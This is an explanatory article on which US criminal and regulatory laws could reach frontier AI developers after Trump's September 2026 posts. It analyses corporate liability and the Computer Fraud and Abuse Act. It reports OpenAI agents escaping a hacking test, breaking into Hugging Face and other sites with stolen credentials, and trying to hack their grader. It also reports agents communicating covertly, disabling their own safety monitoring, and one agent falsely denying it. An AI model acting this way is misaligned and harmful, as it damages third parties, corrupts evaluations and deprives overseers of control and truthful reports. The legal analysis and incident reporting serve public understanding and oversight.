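# The legal powers behind Trump's September 2026 claim that the US can already police AI companies

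## What did Trump say on 14 September 2026, and what was he answering?

On Monday 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the federal government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The leading American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, work on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of these models. Over the weekend before the post, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all supported slowing the technology down, and parts of the plan they backed would need the government's help. Trump replied, in effect, that the government had all the power it needed. How far that is true depends on which laws he could have meant and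 what they let the government do.

### The posts

Trump's sentence about criminal and regulatory power comes from the middle of a longer post. He opened by declaring that AI needs no control or "guardrails" beyond a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. He said his administration had "stopped AI 'people' from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and gave the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who he said was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) and *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (Ewall-Wice, 2026) both report what he wrote next: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump then alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and finished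 by telling "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

Reuters reporters, in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, took Trump to mean that the country already has the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies, which is the natural reading. But Trump named no statute, agency or offence, so any list of the laws behind his claim is a reconstruction. A lawyer can work out which laws would make the claim true, but nobody can tell from the post which laws Trump had in mind, or whether he was thinking of particular ones.

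The post also contains two ideas that are hard to reconcile. One is that a strong president is the only control AI needs, and the other is that the answer lies in legal power. If the first is right, the content of the law hardly matters, but if the second is right, much depends on the wording of the statutes and the willingness of agencies to use them, whoever is president. The two ideas could be compatible if existing laws leave the president wide discretion and a strong president will use it, but Trump did not spell that out.

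His boast about Amodei is the closest the post comes to a concrete case. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports it alongside two episodes, the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk and a temporary government ban on advanced Anthropic technology, imposed through export controls in June. Both were administrative measures against the company, not prosecutions of Amodei or anyone else. If Trump meant these by "stopped", they are relevant to the regulatory half of his claim, but the criminal half still has no example.

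Trump published a second long post the same day, described in Stan (2026), *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and listed it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also wrote that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced it. By late afternoon Trump had added three shorter posts in quick succession, which Raw Story covered in *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). Trump also made his case by telephone when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from him during a live interview at a technology conference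 in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

In the morning Trump argued that the government can deal with AI companies that misbehave, but by the afternoon he was arguing in later posts that the worst danger does not exist. He never said which dangers he would use the existing powers against. This makes the morning's claim hard to test, because a law that lets prosecutors punish an AI company for fraud may be no use against a model that its developer can no longer control.

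### The warnings and the pacing plan

Trump was replying to about a week of alarm, much of it from people at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company, warning that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of this happening within the next decade. Mitchell noted that Trump had already complained of "very negative forces" exaggerating the concerns on Sunday 13 September, during a visit to Ireland.

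On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay that turned the alarm into a policy proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, which had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance.

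The July incident did little economic damage and hurt no one, but Amodei argues that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a forecast from the head of a company with a large stake in the outcome. The danger he wanted governments to take seriously is what specialists call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' wishes in ways they cannot readily stop.

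Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm the work. He did not ask for a halt. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. He argued that today's models provide plenty of evidence, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

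The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models, as well as the finished models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself at once, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.
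- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of this, Amodei wrote, are "legally challenging, and will require government support".
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

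This plan makes Trump's sentence more definite by raising two legal questions. Does any law already let the government place evaluators inside an unwilling company, and does any law let competitors agree to slow down? Terms with China are a separate matter, since power over American companies would not secure them.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the proposal almost immediately, KSL reported. They may have wanted somewhat different things from Washington. The Associated Press described all three men as calling for greater government oversight, but the statements it quoted from Altman were narrower. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and said that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Huang, by contrast, agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive.

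Some people who want more regulation also distrusted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf described the leading AI companies as "unencumbered", nearly the opposite of what Trump had written three days earlier.

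The administration's own message also varied somewhat. According to Mitchell, Vice President JD Vance told reporters moments before Trump's first post that the best way to regulate AI would be a consensus between Congress and the administration. This suggests that Vance saw something left for Congress to do, though it does not contradict Trump's claim, since a government can hold strong powers and still prefer a new law. Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, then backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

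### Criminal power, regulatory power and where they come from

Criminal power is the power to charge a person or company with an offence and seek punishment in court. Federal prosecutors must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, and for most crimes that includes proving that the accused acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. They usually act after something has happened. Regulatory power is the power to set rules, require licences, issue orders or seek civil penalties. An agency that issues licences can refuse one before any harm occurs, and an agency seeking a civil penalty generally faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor.

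Neither kind of power comes with the presidency automatically. The Supreme Court held in 1812, in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin*, that federal courts cannot punish conduct as a crime unless Congress has first made it one. Congress also creates agencies and decides what they may do, and an agency that exceeds its statutory authority (the power an act of Congress gives it) can expect a court to strike the action down. For example, a securities regulator cannot start licensing AI models just because the president wants it to.

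The president also needs legal authority to act. In 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him that power. The same limit applied in 2020, when Trump threatened to "strongly regulate" social media companies or "close them down" after Twitter attached fact-checks to two of his tweets. WHYY's *Trump threatens social media after Twitter fact-checks him* reports that a president cannot do either alone, and that Congress or the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, would have to act.

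An executive order does not get round this, because it is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. On 29 September 2026, for instance, Trump signed one telling the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, but he had to ask Congress to write the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An executive order also cannot by itself create an offence or oblige a company to obtain a licence. It can do so only where Congress has already passed a statute that lets the president or an agency issue binding rules and that punishes people who break them. Congress has done this for exports and for certain emergencies. Trump's main order on AI security, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of companies' models. Making that review compulsory would have required a statute.

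### What Trump has said since

Trump came closest to explaining his claim after a lunch with technology executives at the White House on 29 September. A reporter asked whether the people in the room thought government guardrails or regulations were necessary. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (2026) both report the exchange. He still cited no law. The FBI investigates crimes and the Justice Department prosecutes them, but neither licenses AI models or writes safety rules for them, so the remark supports the criminal part of his September claim but gives little support to the regulatory part. When someone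 asked that day who should be accountable if an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, Trump corrected the term, replying "It's not AI, it's SI," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

The lunch also produced a one-page accord, which Trump signed with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, reported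 that Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, while the question of enforcement remained open.

One line of the accord Trump signed bears directly on his claim of 14 September: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord thus treats outside audits and board oversight of AI safety as something the law might require later. This doesn't prove that the government lacked the power, since a president may prefer persuasion even where he could compel, but it seems at odds with the idea that the government already had everything it needed.

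On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Creating a task force gives the government no new authority over companies. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Over ten weeks he had gone from calling the danger a hoax to calling it manageable, but his resistance to strong new rules had barely changed.

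Amodei has not accepted that existing law is enough. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily in the meantime.

As of early December 2026, no official appears to have said publicly which laws Trump meant. The Justice Department and the FBI are still the only bodies he has named.

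## When could federal prosecutors charge an AI company with a crime?

Three months before his September post, Trump issued an executive order on AI security. Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of federal criminal law against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), names three statutes. 18 U.S.C. 1028 covers identity fraud, such as using someone else's identifying details to commit a crime. 18 U.S.C. 1343 covers wire fraud, meaning schemes to take money or property by deception over electronic communications. 18 U.S.C. 1030 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

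All three laws were already decades old. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, warned that companies testing AI agents with weakened safeguards may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". An executive order cannot create an offence, so the exposure is new only in the practical sense that prosecutors may spend more time on such cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the instruction to the department as ongoing, with no due date.

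Section 4's wording fits people who use AI for hacking much better than the companies that make it. When someone uses an AI tool to attack a bank's network, usually only that person, not the tool's developer, has chosen the target and intends to break in. To convict the developer as an accomplice, prosecutors would have to prove that it took some step to help and intended the crime to succeed, which under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) means knowing about the crime beforehand. Selling a general-purpose model to millions of customers, knowing that a few will misuse it, falls well short of that standard.

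But developers also use their own models, and a company that runs an agent in a test "utilizes AI" in the ordinary sense. In June, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that they expected the Justice Department to bring cases under section 4. They advised companies to prevent staff and outsiders from using the companies' AI agents to reach data without authorisation. Several developers have since disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations with nobody directing them. Whether a company commits a crime when that happens depends on how the law attributes a guilty mind to a company.

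### How a company commits a crime

The starting point is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could treat managers' acts and intentions as the company's own. The railroad's managers had committed a federal offence by secretly paying rebates that let sugar shippers ship below the published rates. The Court rejected the railroad's argument that convicting the company would punish innocent shareholders who had authorised nothing.

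Federal courts have since applied the same approach to crimes generally. A company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits the offence with the required mental state, acts within the scope of the job, and means at least partly to benefit the company. It may be guilty even if it forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction although the hotel's purchasing agent had ignored instructions and threatened to stop buying from a supplier.

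This broad rule may not cover AI agents, even though they also carry out a company's work and sometimes ignore its instructions, because "agent" has a narrower meaning in law than in computing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that courts often follow, says that a computer program cannot be an agent and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an employee who tells an AI agent to break into a rival's server is as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself, and the company may be guilty too. Similarly, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if he did it directly. If no human intended the break-in, though, prosecutors can show a prohibited act but not a guilty mind.

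The argument for courts extending the 1909 rule to fill this gap is much the same as the argument for the original rule. The Supreme Court worried that companies, which did most of the country's business, would escape control if the law could punish only individuals. Companies could escape in a similar way as they hand more work to AI agents. The argument against extending the rule is that criminal punishment normally depends on fault, and a company could then be guilty even if every person in it had taken care.

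AI systems also leave unusual evidence, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps that investigators can read afterwards. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), agents in the July intrusion often wrote that hacking real companies had nothing to do with the assignment, but most continued anyway. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that took part, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If a human employee had written such notes, a prosecutor would need little else to prove intent. But as Cohen and colleagues observe, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

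Even if a court accepted such records as the company's mental state, it would have trouble finding that the benefit requirement was met. The agents were working toward a test score, and cheating on a test spoils the developer's measurement of the model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, tested against the CFAA

The July intrusion, which Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down, began with a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) said it had left off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability, and had restricted the test environment's connection to the outside world. The models got out anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face put the number of actions at about 17,000.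 According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

The CFAA contains several offences that prosecutors might try. They differ mainly in the mental state and the harm that prosecutors must prove.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation, by which the accused obtains information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
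| Computer fraud, 1030(a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation, with intent to defraud, by which the accused obtains something of value | 5 years |
| Intentional damage, 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or commands, and intentionally causing damage | 10 years if it causes certain listed harms, more if someone is badly hurt |
| Reckless damage, 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, recklessly causing damage | 5 years if it causes certain listed harms, otherwise 1 |
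| Damage and loss, 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, causing damage and loss, with no mental state needed for the harm | 1 year |

A company cannot go to prison, but the maximum term decides whether the offence is a felony, which affects the fine.

The CFAA applies to any "person", which Congress defined to include corporations. Hugging Face's servers are "protected computers" because the company does business across state lines. A person can gain access to a computer through autonomous software. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from machine to machine without further direction from him. That ruling would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its software, not the company, accessed the servers. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, thought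 the conduct OpenAI reported would probably fall under the CFAA if a human had done it.

**Authorisation** is the easiest element for prosecutors to prove. Hugging Face had not let the models into its production systems, and they got in partly by using other people's login credentials. Some of those credentials were publicly visible, but that does not give strangers permission to use them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His view might make prosecutors less eager to bring charges, but it isn't permission, and a victim cannot call off a federal prosecution.

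Prosecutors could readily show that the agents obtained information, because OpenAI reported in its technical account that they downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Whether the agents caused damage is more open to argument. The statute defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems, and many courts have held that copying files does not qualify. Prosecutors would have to rely on the agents' other actions, such as running their own code on Hugging Face's machines and taking administrator-level control of some of them. The defence could cite records showing that at least one agent held back from deleting or rebooting anything.

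Loss is simpler, because the CFAA counts the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing a breach. A loss of more than $5,000 is one of the listed harms that can turn reckless damage into a felony, and an intrusion on this scale would surely have cost Hugging Face more than that. Damage to ten or more computers within a year is another listed harm. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's "workers", though lawyers could argue about whether each was a separate computer and whether each was damaged.

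Prosecutors would have serious difficulty proving intent. The access offences require someone to have entered the computer intentionally, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the models to enter Hugging Face. When Congress rewrote the law in 1986, the Senate committee's report said that the prohibited conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective", a passage the court quoted in *Morris*. A lawyers' commentary on Mondaq identified the same obstacle. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, found that some legal experts expected any criminal investigation to face "an extremely high burden" because there was no evidence that the companies had designed their models to hack into outside networks.

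The access OpenAI intended was authorised, because it was entitled to have its models attack targets it had set up for the purpose. A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI did intend hacking, since it instructed the models to exploit software, and that they merely hit the wrong target. Criminal law often accepts that kind of reasoning. If a man shoots at one person and kills another, his intent to kill still counts. But that reasoning depends on the intended act being a crime, and the attack OpenAI intended was lawful.

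The computer fraud offence requires intent to defraud, which raises the same problem. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive Hugging Face, although using other people's credentials looks deceptive.

**Recklessness.** Cohen and colleagues see a way round the problem in the reckless damage offence, but that offence still requires intentional access. The wording they quote covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness is enough only for the damage. They argue, plausibly, that a company could be reckless if it ran a highly capable model with its safeguards deliberately off and some connection to the outside world.

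Their two precedents do not remove that difficulty. Morris had not meant to crash anyone's computer, but he had written his program to enter machines he had no right to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a software update allegedly damaged a customer's car, the manufacturer had sent the update deliberately. In both cases, a person had decided where the software should go. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker the comparison of an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked. That describes carelessness well, but for a CFAA charge prosecutors would need to show that someone at the company meant the software to enter another party's computer.

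If recklessness about access were enough, the July case would be much harder to decide. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and OpenAI's reports contain evidence on both sides. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline. They closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

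Outside research had also given some warning. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to a paper published in May, with OpenAI staff among its 16 authors, on the same test the models were taking in July. One model captured 210 of the "flags" that mark a successful attack, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different weakness from the one assigned. This showed that models stray from their instructions while hacking, but it is weaker evidence that they would leave the test and attack a third party.

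In OpenAI's favour, the company had tried to isolate the test and had tightened its controls after the July outage, and the agents then escaped through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Prosecutors might answer that a company knows everything its employees collectively know. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but other courts have been reluctant to infer criminal intent by combining what several innocent people each knew. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. A jury might consider that reckless, or it might see an ordinary failure to recognise what the signals meant together.

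Before any trial, OpenAI could also argue that its tests were good-faith security research. Since 2022, the Justice Department's charging policy for the CFAA has directed prosecutors to decline cases of such research, which includes testing for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI ran its tests to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they needed. But the policy is mainly about people who probe a system to find and fix its weaknesses, and nobody was trying to make Hugging Face more secure. The policy also does not bind courts.

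### What changes once a company knows

There were other intrusions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration, it said, had left some test environments connected. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. In September Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of at least four more OpenAI incidents, in which agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to. At least one of these began with a simple request to retrieve data, so the behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests.

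By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. American prosecutors could in principle pursue such a case, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications.

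Most of the 19 incidents dated from May or June, before the Hugging Face intrusion in July, but they would show that OpenAI had fair warning only if its staff knew about them before the intrusion. In May, for example, agents in a separate training run used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. A prosecutor would want to know whether any employee noticed the May activity at the time, and what that employee did next.

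A developer that tests a capable agent today with a difficult task, weak containment and little supervision can no longer say it was unaware of the danger. Each disclosed incident makes recklessness easier to prove, including incidents at other companies that the developer's staff have read about.

Prosecutors might also try to prove wilful blindness, which can take the place of knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the accused must believe it is very likely that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. A company that switched off its logs to avoid seeing what its agents were doing might meet this test, but slow or disorganised monitoring would not be enough.

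But neither idea solves the main problem with a CFAA case, which is proving that the access was intentional. Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, and recklessness is not intent, however strong the proof. Prosecutors would have a better chance in two situations. In the first, a company's staff discover an intrusion in progress and let it run, because from that moment a person has chosen to continue. By OpenAI's account, this did not happen in July. It found suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems. In the second, a company has seen the same set-up lead to break-ins so often that another is practically certain, and runs it again unchanged. Courts sometimes treat knowing that a result is nearly certain as equivalent to intending it. The Senate committee's phrase "conscious objective"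 makes that harder to argue under the CFAA, but a judge might accept the argument if the facts were bad enough.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks considered and who approved it. Such a record can show that a company took the risk seriously, but it can also show who knew about the risk, so it will help careful companies more than careless ones.

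Congress could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly run or release an AI system that then breaks into computers. Mishcon de Reya raises the same possibility for Britain, whose Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990. Federal law already makes carelessness a crime in some other industries, but it has no comparable offence for AI. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a company commits an offence if it negligently discharges pollutants into protected waters.

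### Crimes that do not involve hacking

Other federal crimes could apply to a frontier developer, but most of the serious ones require knowledge or intent too.

A leading worry about frontier models is that they might help someone without the necessary expertise make a biological weapon. 18 U.S.C. 175 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A terrorist who used a chatbot's advice to grow a pathogen would be guilty, but the chatbot's developer would not be unless someone there knew what the terrorist was doing. The section also doesn't forbid building a model that can give such advice, because a model is not a biological agent, toxin or delivery system.

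A less familiar law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute instructions for making one, with the intent that the information be used for a violent federal crime or with the knowledge that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, no human at the company knows who is asking or why.

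The law on material support for terrorism is wider. Under 18 U.S.C. 2339A, it is a crime to provide support "knowing or intending" that it will help someone prepare or carry out any of a long list of offences, including those under section 175 and some attacks on computers. Support can mean almost any service, including expert advice, so access to a frontier model could well qualify. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies.

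In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how much a company must know about a dangerous customer. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack had sued social media companies for letting the group use their platforms. The Court ruled for the companies, partly because they had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. That was a civil claim under a different section, so the ruling does not settle what 2339A means, but an AI developer would certainly cite it. The developer's defence would be much weaker if its safety team had flagged a user who was planning an attack and the company had kept the account open. A company that monitors its users closely will therefore acquire guilty knowledge more often than one that hardly looks, which gives companies a reason to monitor less. The rule on wilful blindness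 counters that incentive only where a company has avoided looking on purpose.

False statements may be the most realistic basis for a charge, because people at the company make them. 18 U.S.C. 1001 forbids anyone to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, whether or not they are under oath. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in most cases. The law could apply even when a company deals with the government voluntarily. For example, a developer may decline to offer its model for review under Executive Order 14409, but if it takes part and lies about the test results, it could be committing a felony.

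False statements to Congress could also lead to charges. Section 1001 covers them only in certain matters, including investigations under the authority of a committee or subcommittee. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the intrusion. There is no indication that OpenAI's answers were false.

The section generally does not cover silence unless some other law required disclosure. It also does not cover honest mistakes, which AI systems may make more common. OpenAI said in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases, and that one of them had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If staff believed such a denial and repeated it to a federal agency, they would be making a false statement without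 knowing it was false.

An executive can be convicted of covering up a hack that outsiders carried out. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the company's security. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers and concealed the theft from the FTC. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of concealing a felony. Uber avoided charges by admitting what had happened and agreeing to cooperate.

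Lying to obtain money or property can also be prosecuted as wire fraud. If executives sold a model by describing safeguards they knew did not exist, prosecutors could charge them and the company, and the executives could face up to 20 years in prison. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and security in a civil suit under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards. For a federal fraud conviction, prosecutors would have to prove that particular people knew the promises were false and meant to use them to cheat customers or investors.

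Wilful breaches of export controls and criminal agreements between competitors can also bring federal charges, and states have criminal laws of their own.

### What a conviction or settlement could do

The basic fines are small for the industry. Under 18 U.S.C. 3571, an organisation faces up to $500,000 for a felony and $200,000 for a more serious misdemeanour. A court may instead impose up to twice the gain from the offence or twice the loss it caused, which can be far more. In the Hugging Face case, though, OpenAI gained little or nothing from the break-in, and the clean-up cost would probably be trivial for a company of its size. A court can also order a convicted company to compensate victims and place it on probation for up to five years, on condition that it reforms its procedures, and convicted employees can go to prison.

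Prosecutors often settle with large companies before trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the government files charges but does not pursue them while the company keeps certain promises, usually for two or three years. The company typically admits the facts, pays a penalty, improves its compliance and cooperates with investigators. If it keeps its promises, the government drops the charges. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the government files no charges.

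Some of these settlements also require the company to pay an independent monitor to examine its conduct and report to the government. Such monitors are the nearest thing in criminal law to the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed. A prosecutor could insist on a monitor with expertise in AI safety and access to training runs. But the prosecutor would first need a credible criminal charge, and the monitor would start after the offence and leave after a few years. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division told its prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly and to control their cost.

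Prosecutors can win heavy penalties when a law fits the harm, as they did after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers. BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter, to environmental offences and to obstructing Congress. It agreed to pay $4 billion and accept two monitors, one for safety and one for ethics. The manslaughter law applies to deaths on vessels and requires only negligence, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone at BP had foreseen or intended the explosion.

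Boeing's case gives less reason to hope that settlements will make companies safer. In 2021 the company entered a deferred prosecution agreement over false statements to aviation regulators about the 737 Max, two of which had crashed and killed 346 people. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and victims' families, but did not have to accept an independent monitor. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. A judge rejected the plea deal that followed. The department then chose to drop the case in exchange for further payments and promises, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

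### Investigations and charges so far

As of early December 2026, no public report shows the Justice Department charging a frontier developer with a crime or investigating one as a suspect. There could still be an investigation, because federal grand juries work in secret and companies do not always disclose subpoenas.

The FBI knew about the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone identified the attacker, and that people familiar with the matter told Reuters the FBI had heard of the breach before OpenAI noticed what its models were doing. Tucker reports that the FBI's director has called autonomous attacks "the new frontier". None of this shows that the bureau regards OpenAI as a suspect.

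The known federal action against the companies is civil. In October, the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). An agency can subpoena documents without accusing anyone of a crime, but destroying or falsifying those documents could be a crime.

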